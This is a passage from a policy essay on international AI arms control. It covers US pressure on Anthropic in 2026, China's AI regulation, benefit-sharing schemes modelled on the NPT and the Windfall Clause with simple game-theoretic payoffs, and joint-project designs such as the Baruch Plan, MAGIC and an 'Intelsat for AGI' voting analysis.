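The US government has few rules specifically for frontier developers, but in 2026 it put heavy pressure on individual companies. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use them for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before.

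Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend it. The government issued its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and withdrew it within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic promised stronger safeguards and early access to future models. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with approved partners, while federal agencies tested it.

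In September the White House returned to a gentler approach. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the executive order Trump signed the same day places no obligations on private parties. At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

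These measures show that Washington can hurt a developer quickly, but they would be a poor basis for an agreement with a rival. They covered who could use a model and when, but none limited what a company could train. They were also inconsistent, since the government punished Anthropic in February for restricting its models too much and in June for letting too many people use them. A rival would want to know that American restraint could survive a court case or a change of mind in the White House.

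The Chinese government has more regular powers over AI companies. Sheehan describes a system of mandatory registration and testing of models, backed by technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. He considers China's AI rules the most extensive in the world and thinks they have not dramatically slowed innovation. Segal accepts that the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state sometimes differ, but has little doubt that the Communist Party is "in command".

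Beijing could therefore probably impose a limit on its developers more easily than Washington could. But it designed its early rules to control information online, and only later extended them to products such as companion chatbots and AI agents. Research on frontier AI safety is also newer in China than in the United States. A regulator that is good at testing whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics may not know how to test whether an AI system can evade human control.

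Strong state power over companies also gives the other side a reason for distrust. China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of civilian technology to its armed forces. American negotiators might fear that the Chinese Communist Party would secretly order a company to break the agreement, while Chinese negotiators might doubt that Washington could make its companies keep it.

### Why a few firms might be easier to govern than many states

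Private ownership may also have advantages for arms control. Developers in the United States produced 50 of the notable models of 2025 and those in China produced 30, so two governments have authority over most of the important companies. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, by contrast, need the cooperation of nearly every state. A company also has no army and no sovereign right to defend itself. Its government can search its offices and prosecute its directors, and the company relies on that government's courts to protect its property. The US government took two of Anthropic's models offline overnight, which no foreign power could have done to a rival's missiles.

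Companies also depend on a few chip suppliers. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Makers of advanced chips rely on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Governments that controlled these suppliers could slow a developer without inspecting its software.

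The profit motive can also help, because a government can pay a company to stop. In the example at g = 4, a payment of just over 2.5 would make the firm hold back. Each state would gain 16 by moving from a race to mutual restraint, so it could easily afford the payment. But the offer might tempt other firms to threaten to race so that they get paid too.

This is a good answer to the claim that private ownership makes AI ungovernable, but it is less convincing as evidence that governing AI would be easy. The number of developers may not stay small if companies keep publishing capable models. According to a CNAS report that Fried quotes, at least seven Chinese developers have formidable systems that anyone can download. The world also already has AI chips equivalent to about 17 million H100s, enough for roughly a million clusters at the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's proposal, though many of the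 chips are in large data centres.

Competition over the chip supply could start a conflict. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims, and Ferguson thinks Beijing may try to take control of the Taiwan Strait partly to secure the chips. The United States already uses its influence over the chip supply to keep China behind, and China would have little reason to accept the same controls as a tool of common security unless they limited American developers too.

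Governments may also hesitate to use their power over companies they need. Segal notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while US forces were using Claude in operations against Iran.

### The comparison with Cold War contractors

Private companies also helped build the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. Lockheed made the Polaris submarine missile and Boeing made the Minuteman. The contracts were profitable and the contractors lobbied for more, but the US government still signed arms control treaties and kept them. One view drawn from this history is that frontier AI developers are simply the latest contractors, and that a government that wants restraint can get it from them too.

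The comparison shows that private profit does not rule out restraint. But the US government was the only lawful buyer of American nuclear missiles. It paid for their development, set the specifications and owned the finished weapons. It could comply with a treaty by ordering fewer missiles, and it did not need a contractor to tell it what they could do.

Frontier developers get most of their funding and sales from outside government. Segal compares about $3.3 billion in US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion in private American investment in AI in 2024. The comparison omits military spending and uses different years, but neither easily explains so large a gap. A government that provides so little of the money cannot stop the work by cancelling a contract.

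After a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic lost access to new Pentagon contracts, but it released two more advanced models less than four months later. A missile maker that refused the Pentagon's terms would have had nobody else to sell its missiles to.

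## Benefit-sharing as a reason to accept restraint

If the economic gains from AI tempt states to race, governments could try to make restraint economically rewarding too. Benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or a share of the profits. Nuclear policy offers a precedent.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It allows the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to keep them. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible. All members also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, an obligation that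 falls mainly on the five.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't use civilian nuclear material for weapons. A member without nuclear weapons has to declare all its nuclear material and keep accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody moves material between visits. If enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, they aim to notice early enough for other governments to respond.

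For a long time these safeguards covered little beyond what a state chose to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

Civilian help also contributed directly to some weapons programmes. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, then used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. India called the test a peaceful explosion, and it had never joined the NPT. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take back the reactor or what Indian scientists had learned by running it.

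Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, so the bargain cannot have failed badly. But the offer of reactors was probably not the main reason so few states have them. Many countries that could have built a bomb had an ally with nuclear weapons to protect them. The treaty also caused resentment. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that the treaty's restrictions created lasting inequalities between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, which have become more contentious over time.

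In Article IV of the NPT, the nuclear powers offered access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The two superpowers did not use this offer to restrain each other, and they went on building warheads for years after they signed. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for persuading countries without frontier AI to stay out of the race than for persuading the United States and China to leave it.

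### Resources, access and profits

Dennis and colleagues, in their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish three things that a country could share.

It could share the resources that developers use to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled staff and information about training methods. Governments that are trying to accumulate chips are unlikely to give them away, so Dennis and colleagues suggest subsidies for cloud computing or a common pool of computing power, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN. Governments, charities, development banks or the cloud companies would pay. Sharing resources would give recipients the most independence, because they could train their own systems, but they might also train dangerous ones or enter the race. Each resource is also of little use without the others. Chips need engineers to run them, for example,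 and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

A benefit-sharing scheme could share access to finished systems, by letting people use a model over the internet or by publishing its weights. Developers could fund this by charging poorer countries less, or governments could subsidise the price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. The main risks are misuse and dependence on the provider. Access may still be the easiest form of benefit-sharing to start with, since companies already want more customers.

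Another option is to share the profits. Companies could give away part of what they earn, governments could tax them and spend more on foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Shareholders or taxpayers would bear the cost. Money carries no dangerous capability by itself, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. However, it gives them no say in how AI develops, and the donor may not pay. Donors would also have to decide whether to pay governments, some of which are corrupt, or their citizens directly.

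### Sharing for development and sharing with conditions

Most proposals for benefit-sharing aim to reduce inequality between countries. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from T7, the think-tank network that advises the G7, calls on rich governments to invest and share knowledge because poorer countries have few alternatives to foreign providers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends shared public models and datasets, and patent pools like those that made some medicines cheaper. None of these proposals requires recipients to give anything up, so they do little to change whether a state races to develop advanced AI.

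Conditional sharing is closer to the NPT because a country receives the benefit only while it belongs to an agreement and complies with it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might bargain with AI benefits, describes two uses for conditional sharing.

One purpose of benefit-sharing is to persuade countries to join a coalition for safe AI. Under Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", members would regulate AI at home and keep high-risk systems from spreading. Shared benefits would compensate them for the cost of regulation. Some plans would also restrict trade in AI products with countries that stay outside.

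The other purpose of benefit-sharing is to protect the lead of the state that is ahead. The United States might pay or reassure its competitors so that they stop their most dangerous work, then use the time to make its own systems safer. This is an unusual way to pursue common security, since it preserves the superiority that the Palme Commission wanted states to give up.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The last element makes it resemble the NPT, but the framework mainly concerns what Adan and colleagues call Global Majority countries, broadly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America, few of which could build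 frontier AI soon.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) likewise see benefit-sharing as an inducement for states that are not at the forefront. They also think a treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. A benefit that attracts Kenya or Vietnam can widen a coalition and make it harder for a developer to move somewhere with no rules, but it doesn't give either superpower a reason to stop.

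### How large the benefit must be

When the economic gain from racing (g) is 15, the earlier game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 0 if both hold back, 10 if it races alone, −5 if both race and −30 if it holds back while its rival races.

Now suppose that each state also receives a benefit b, but only while both hold back. Mutual restraint is then worth b. If b is more than 10, a state no longer wants to race while its rival holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. In general, b has to exceed g + a − p1·L, which is what a state would gain by racing alone.

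Restraint would be fragile if the benefit b were barely above 10. At b = 11, a state would have to be 96 percent sure that its rival was holding back. The required confidence would fall to 83 percent at b = 15. At b = 22.5 it would fall to 67 percent, which was enough when AI brought no economic gain.

The benefit must also be something a cheater would lose. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, a cheater would keep the benefit half the time, and b would have to exceed 20. If the state also saw only an even chance of receiving the benefit in the first place, b would have to exceed 40. Even 10 is two-thirds of the state's expected economic gain from racing. Actual offers are tiny by comparison. The US government's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million in 2024 to help developing countries, and Alibaba alone has since announced more than 500 times that amount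 for its superintelligence plan.

The two rivals cannot solve this by paying each other. If one pays the other 11, the recipient has a reason to hold back, but the payer gets −11 from restraint and 10 from racing alone, so its temptation to race grows from 10 to 21. Each state needs more than 10 from restraint, which means more than 20 between them, and a transfer leaves their total at 0.

A payment can keep two rivals in an agreement if one is much more cautious than the other. A state that expects no economic gain would lose 5 by racing alone, so it could pay its rival up to 5 and still prefer the agreement. If the rival expects a gain of 9, racing alone is worth 4 to it, so a payment of 4.5 would keep both states in the agreement. But if the rival expects a gain of 15, it would want more than 10, and the cautious state would do better to race than to pay that much.

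### What cooperation could produce

If both rivals expect large gains, the benefit has to come from a surplus that cooperation creates and that neither could get by racing. The lower risk of catastrophe does not count toward this surplus, because it is already included in the payoffs.

Trade is the most obvious source of shared benefits. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. If it lifted the restrictions as part of an agreement, Chinese companies would get better chips and American companies would get more customers. The United States could stop further deliveries if China broke the agreement. But China would keep the chips it already had, much as India kept its reactor, and could use them to train a forbidden model. The chips would therefore have to go to monitored data centres.

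Governments might create this kind of surplus artificially. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. The recipient would be no better off than before the restriction and would distrust the next offer.

Joint research could also produce a surplus if the two countries' scientists discovered more together than they would separately, for instance about new medicines or how to control AI. However, a state that left the agreement would keep the results it had already seen, so only the prospect of future results would give it a reason to stay.

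Shared warnings about cyberattacks or new pathogens would be easier to cut off, and they would also help the sender, because attacks and epidemics can cross borders. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit, which shows that rivals can exchange useful information without much trust. But warnings are probably worth far less than two-thirds of the economic gains from advanced AI.

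Other countries could also add to the surplus. An AI catastrophe would harm them too, and they have things both superpowers want, such as large markets and, in the Dutch case, the machines that make advanced chips. They could offer both powers better terms while the agreement lasted. The offer would be a stronger incentive if a state that held back kept those terms even after its rival broke the agreement. On the numbers above, a benefit of more than 25 that continued in this way would make a state hold back whatever its rival did.

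These benefits seem unlikely to add up to 10 for each side when g is 15. They might be enough when g is only a little above 5, where the trust dilemma ends. At g = 7, for example, racing alone is worth 2, so a fairly modest package of trade and shared research could outweigh it. Benefit-sharing is therefore more promising alongside an agreement that keeps most of today's AI legal, because such an agreement lowers the gain that the benefits have to match.

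### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and other researchers developed in 2019. An AI company would promise to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever became enormous, and a trust or an international body could distribute the money. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the threshold could be a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. One percent would be more than a trillion dollars a year, more than any company has ever made in profit.

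The promise is easier to obtain than a donation today because the threshold for payment is so far away that signing costs a company almost nothing. But by the time the payment fell due, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and would have a trillion-dollar incentive to avoid paying.

Shareholders might object before then. Directors of an ordinary company have a duty to its owners, and a gift on this scale could conflict with that duty. Supporters of the clause reply that a generous promise improves a company's reputation, which may also serve its owners. If the promise is legally binding from the start, later shareholders also know about it when they buy. Dennis and colleagues accept that the reputational argument may weaken when the sums are very large.

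OpenAI's history gives some idea of the pressure to abandon benefit-sharing. It once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. By early 2025 it was planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors, and it did so later that year. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't oblige them to give any profit away.

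A government can deal with the shareholders more simply, by taxing them, but it then faces the difficulty of persuading voters to send the money abroad. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's decades-old target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. A recipient could depend less on future generosity by insisting on shares instead of a promise, and some proposals for joint projects would reserve shares for countries that don't join.

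Another weakness of the Windfall Clause as a way to restrain states is that it pays out after someone has won the race, whether or not the recipient held back. It can still reduce the fear of losing, but this helps mainly states that are already close to trusting each other. At g = 3, if a state that raced alone had to give the loser a third of its economic gain, the confidence that each state needs in its rival would fall from 87 percent to 80 percent. At g = 15, giving away a third would still leave a state with 5 from racing alone, so the prisoner's dilemma would remain.

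### Dangerous capabilities and access that a provider can withdraw

Sharing AI itself is riskier than sharing money because AI is dual-use. Sharing it can also encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology narrows the gap between the leading country and a lagging one. The lagging country may then decide it has a chance of winning and join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

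Providers can limit these risks by choosing what they share, such as a specialised medical model instead of a general one, or a general model at least a generation behind the frontier. If they keep the model on their own computers, they can watch for misuse and cut off anyone responsible. Cloud companies could also check that customers are using shared chips to run existing models, not to train new ones. Controls built into the chips might do this more reliably, but engineers still have to show that they would work.

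These precautions reduce the value of the offer, and benefits that are safe enough to give a rival may be too small to influence it. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all unavailable in China, so access to them would have been new. But a country with strong models of its own has little use for an older American one.

Access that a provider can withdraw also carries a political risk. An agreement needs a benefit that can be cut off when a state cheats, and remote access suits this better than a reactor or a published model. But the provider could also cut it off for other reasons. Dennis and colleagues worry that countries will come to rely on foreign AI for public services and then have to accept whatever their provider demands. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for every user, which gave anyone who depends on American AI reason to fear losing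 access.

A neutral body could instead decide whether a member had broken the agreement. Members would agree in advance what counted as a violation, and the provider could suspend the benefit only if that body found one. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly suggests placing valuable resources in escrow, so that a party that broke the agreement would lose them. Money would be easy to place in escrow, but it would be much harder to do this with a model that runs on an American company's servers, under American law.

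Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are pessimistic about all such arrangements as long as Washington and Beijing set the terms. They see AI benefit-sharing turning into a contest for influence, like foreign aid. They note that poorer countries have often let researchers use their genetic resources without getting fair access to the resulting medicines. They also note that space exploration was promised to benefit all humankind but has mostly benefited the space powers. Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to bargain collectively, perhaps led by India, whose market AI companies badly want.

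### A rival that wants parity

The United States and China both see themselves as providers of AI benefits. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China named "shared benefits" as one of its main principles and promised AI infrastructure and services to developing countries. A government that presents itself as a donor may take offense at a rival's offer of payment. It may also object that money would not protect it from a country with far superior AI.

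At g = 15, this fear makes it too expensive for the leader to pay its rival to stay behind. The leader gets 10 by racing alone and −5 if both race, so it would pay at most 15 to race alone. The rival gets −30 if it stays behind and −5 if it races, so it would demand more than 25 to stay behind.

A deal becomes possible if the leader uses its lead to be careful. Suppose this care reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 2 percent. The leader would then pay up to 23, and the rival would accept anything above 17. On these numbers, the two can agree on a price only if the leader's risk is below 5 percent. The rival would have to trust the leader's claim that its risk is that low and its promise to make the payments.

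Small, reversible steps could build some trust at the start. Each side could make a limited concession, check that the other had done the same and then go further. For example, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so it could resume work if the United States broke its word. But *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes that such methods may stop working as AI advances. A state with overwhelming military superiority could cancel its payments without fear of the consequences. A rival that foresaw this might reject the deal from the beginning, even if the leading state meant to keep it.

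The essay therefore separates benefit-sharing from what it calls power-sharing, in which the leader gives up some of its advantage. The leader might share military technology with its rival or let the rival help decide how to develop and use the most advanced systems. A rival with a veto over those systems would depend less on the leader's promises about what it would do after winning. But the leader would have to accept a foreign government's control over its most valuable technology, and in the United States that technology belongs to private companies.

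## Joint projects and shared ownership

A rival that doubts a promise of payment might accept part-ownership instead. In a joint project, several governments own or oversee an AI development effort, so each has some say in what the project builds and when it stops. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

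Scientists called for international control of nuclear weapons before anyone had tested one. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr prepared a memorandum for President Franklin Roosevelt warning of an arms race. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and start negotiating. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Bohr thought the powers would need some "guarantee of common security". The Palme Commission used the phrase "common security" 38 years later.

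In early 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led a study of how international control of atomic energy might work. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspectors could keep national nuclear programmes peaceful. They proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own all the world's uranium and other fissionable raw materials and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries would keep their power stations and peaceful research, under licence and inspection.

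The authority would also do its own research, including research on weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that an agency without this expertise would not know enough to recognise new threats.

The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would be left without facilities while its rival had them all. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages once the authority was running. The plan's one serious technical flaw was that it relied on supplying power stations with "denatured" material. Scientists then thought such material could be made unusable in a bomb, but it cannot.

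President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch kept the authority but returned mining and refining to private industry, perhaps to protect the industry's independence. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no Security Council member be able to veto it. The original report had deliberately avoided discussing punishment and the veto, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

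Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secrecy about its atomic research and about its uranium and thorium. The United States would learn both secrets before deciding whether to continue, and could then withdraw having given up almost nothing.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed before it knew whether the Soviet Union was building them.

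The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN in October that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Soviet officials also worried about seeming to oppose all inspection. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A dispatch by Kihss in *1946*, a collection of that year's reporting, describes Gromyko again objecting to losing the veto. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council.

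The veto was probably not the main reason the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real punishment would have been war, however the Security Council voted. In August 1945, Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He did not want foreign inspectors in the country and believed he could catch up. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not do so either.

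He may have been right about Truman. Many American officials wanted the bomb to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army in Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. They warn against drawing firm lessons from a single case, but the dispute over stages would arise in any joint AI project. One country is usually ahead, and it is hard to find an order of concessions that leaves neither side exposed if the other quits halfway.

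### Three designs for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) calls for a single international laboratory to do all the most advanced AI work. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led organisation modelled on the one that built the first global satellite network. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development in companies and spread their shares around the world.

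| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The governments that sign its treaty | Governments and companies that buy shares in an international organisation | Shareholders around the world, in one company or several |
| Votes | No rule proposed | In proportion to shares, but companies have no vote | In proportion to shares, with more votes for some classes of share |
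| Role of firms | Cloud companies block large training runs elsewhere | Build the systems under contract and can buy non-voting shares | Own and develop the systems |
| Treatment of rivals | The United States and China could launch it together | China can join, but not as a founder | Rivals can buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country |

### One laboratory for everyone

MAGIC would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which the MIRI researchers also chose two years later. Cloud companies would have to block larger runs, and members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

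The laboratory would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more powerful systems; if not, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. The staff would work in separate groups on computers not connected to the internet, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

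They expect the first results to be scientific discoveries, perhaps in medicine, which the laboratory could give to every member at little cost. Profits from general-purpose AI would come much later, if at all.

MAGIC comes closer to common security than the other designs, because both superpowers would stop their own work and neither would get ahead. But it has no voting rule. If China and the United States each had a veto, either could block the laboratory's decisions. If a majority could decide, either might lose a vote on a system that could threaten its survival, a kind of risk the Soviet Union refused to take in 1946.

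Housing MAGIC at a single site also means that, if it broke up, whoever got into the building first could take the most advanced AI in the world. Oppenheimer's plan would have left each side with some of the plants if the authority broke up. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though they note that this would be harder to secure and control.

They also set aside whether governments would agree to any of this. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first adopting national bans, then turning them into a treaty. In 2023, bans in those countries might have covered nearly all the important developers. Chinese developers now build many of the notable models, so bans that left out China would leave a large gap.

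*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, takes the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments failed to agree on an Atomic Development Authority, and eleven years later, in 1957, they created the much weaker IAEA.

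### The original Intelsat

Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent because it worked and made money. In 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes the likely alternative, a private satellite network planned by AT&T. The company handled almost all of America's international telephone traffic and had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. But the US government wanted those countries to receive American broadcasts and stay out of the Soviet camp.

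In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company mandated to build a global system with other nations. Telecommunications carriers owned half of the company and the public owned the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the president appointed three more directors.

Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to set up Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Members put in capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to inventions and technical data. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered the globe, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

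Each member's share of the vote depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The United States made the most international calls, so it started with 60.1 percent. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent, enough to block any decision.

However, the United States could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent beyond the American vote, which required at least some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could eventually overrule Europe on these matters. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

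The European governments had considered building a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because the agreements were temporary and they expected to be in a stronger position when they renegotiated. They were right, and the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT by 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. By the end of the Cold War, rich countries had less reason to support it, and they privatised it in 2001.

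Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a lucrative technology even without much pressure, but the United States shared it with its allies. It kept the UN out of the negotiations because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and that poorer countries would demand equal votes. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. For Washington this was a victory over a rival, very different from the joint safety Palme had in mind.

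The armed forces also ran their own classified satellites, so the United States could share the commercial network without sharing its most sensitive technology. This would be harder with AI, because companies and armed forces might rely on the same model.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill wants the new organisation to build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. It would then build superintelligence. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips.

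Members would need the organisation's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than any company would otherwise attempt. MacAskill hopes this would give the organisation a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

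America's partners would have some leverage in the negotiations because they could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or to stop their citizens from working on American projects. MacAskill believes the United States might also welcome their money and talent. He calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong, but he gives enough detail to show how the voting would work.

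### Who would win a vote

The United States would own 52 percent of the organisation, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train forbidden models or attack members. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, but only countries could vote.

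The table assumes that countries in good standing can vote with their 10 percent. The proposal leaves this unclear, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

| | Share of ownership | Votes if countries buy the whole 23 percent | Votes if companies buy the whole 23 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Other founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
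| Countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Buyers of the remaining shares | 23% | 23% | 0% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them by itself. Major decisions, including which company builds the system, when to release it and whether to change the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes.

Suppose first that countries buy all the shares on sale. The United States then has 52 percent of the votes, the figure in Forethought's summary of the plan. The founders, including the United States, together have 67 percent, barely more than two-thirds. If a founder with an average stake of just under 2 percent disagreed, the rest would need votes from outside the group to reach two-thirds.

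Suppose that companies buy the whole 23 percent and their shares carry no votes. The United States would then own 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or 67.5 percent of the voting shares, and could pass a major decision without an ally. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought the shares on sale. If countries in good standing could not vote either, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies had bought 12 percent.

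As a separate safeguard against this, MacAskill proposes that two-thirds of the founding members, each counted equally, must also agree to any major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of five others, however many votes it had. But this rule appears only in the main proposal. The draft treaty at the end of the same document requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention a count of founders. Under that wording, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone if it held 67.5 percent of the votes.

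The founders of Intelsat required decisions to have another 12.5 percent of the vote in addition to the American vote, so the United States could not decide alone, however large its share became.

Votes would also be worthless if the United States took over the data centres, half of which would be on its territory. MacAskill therefore wants leaders from every founding country to have access to switches that can shut the data centres down. If engineers can find a way, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

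### China's place in the plan

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes Washington would not accept it. He encourages China to join later, and also leaves out Taiwan to make membership easier for Beijing to accept. But China would have very little power as a member. Half of the 10 percent for countries in good standing would be divided equally and half by population, so China would receive about 0.9 percent if every country qualified. Even if it then bought the entire 23 percent on sale, it would have about 24 percent of the votes, well short of the third needed to block a major decision.

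If China stayed outside but stopped training frontier models, it would still get its 0.9 percent, along with cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training them, members would cut it off from all trade in AI.

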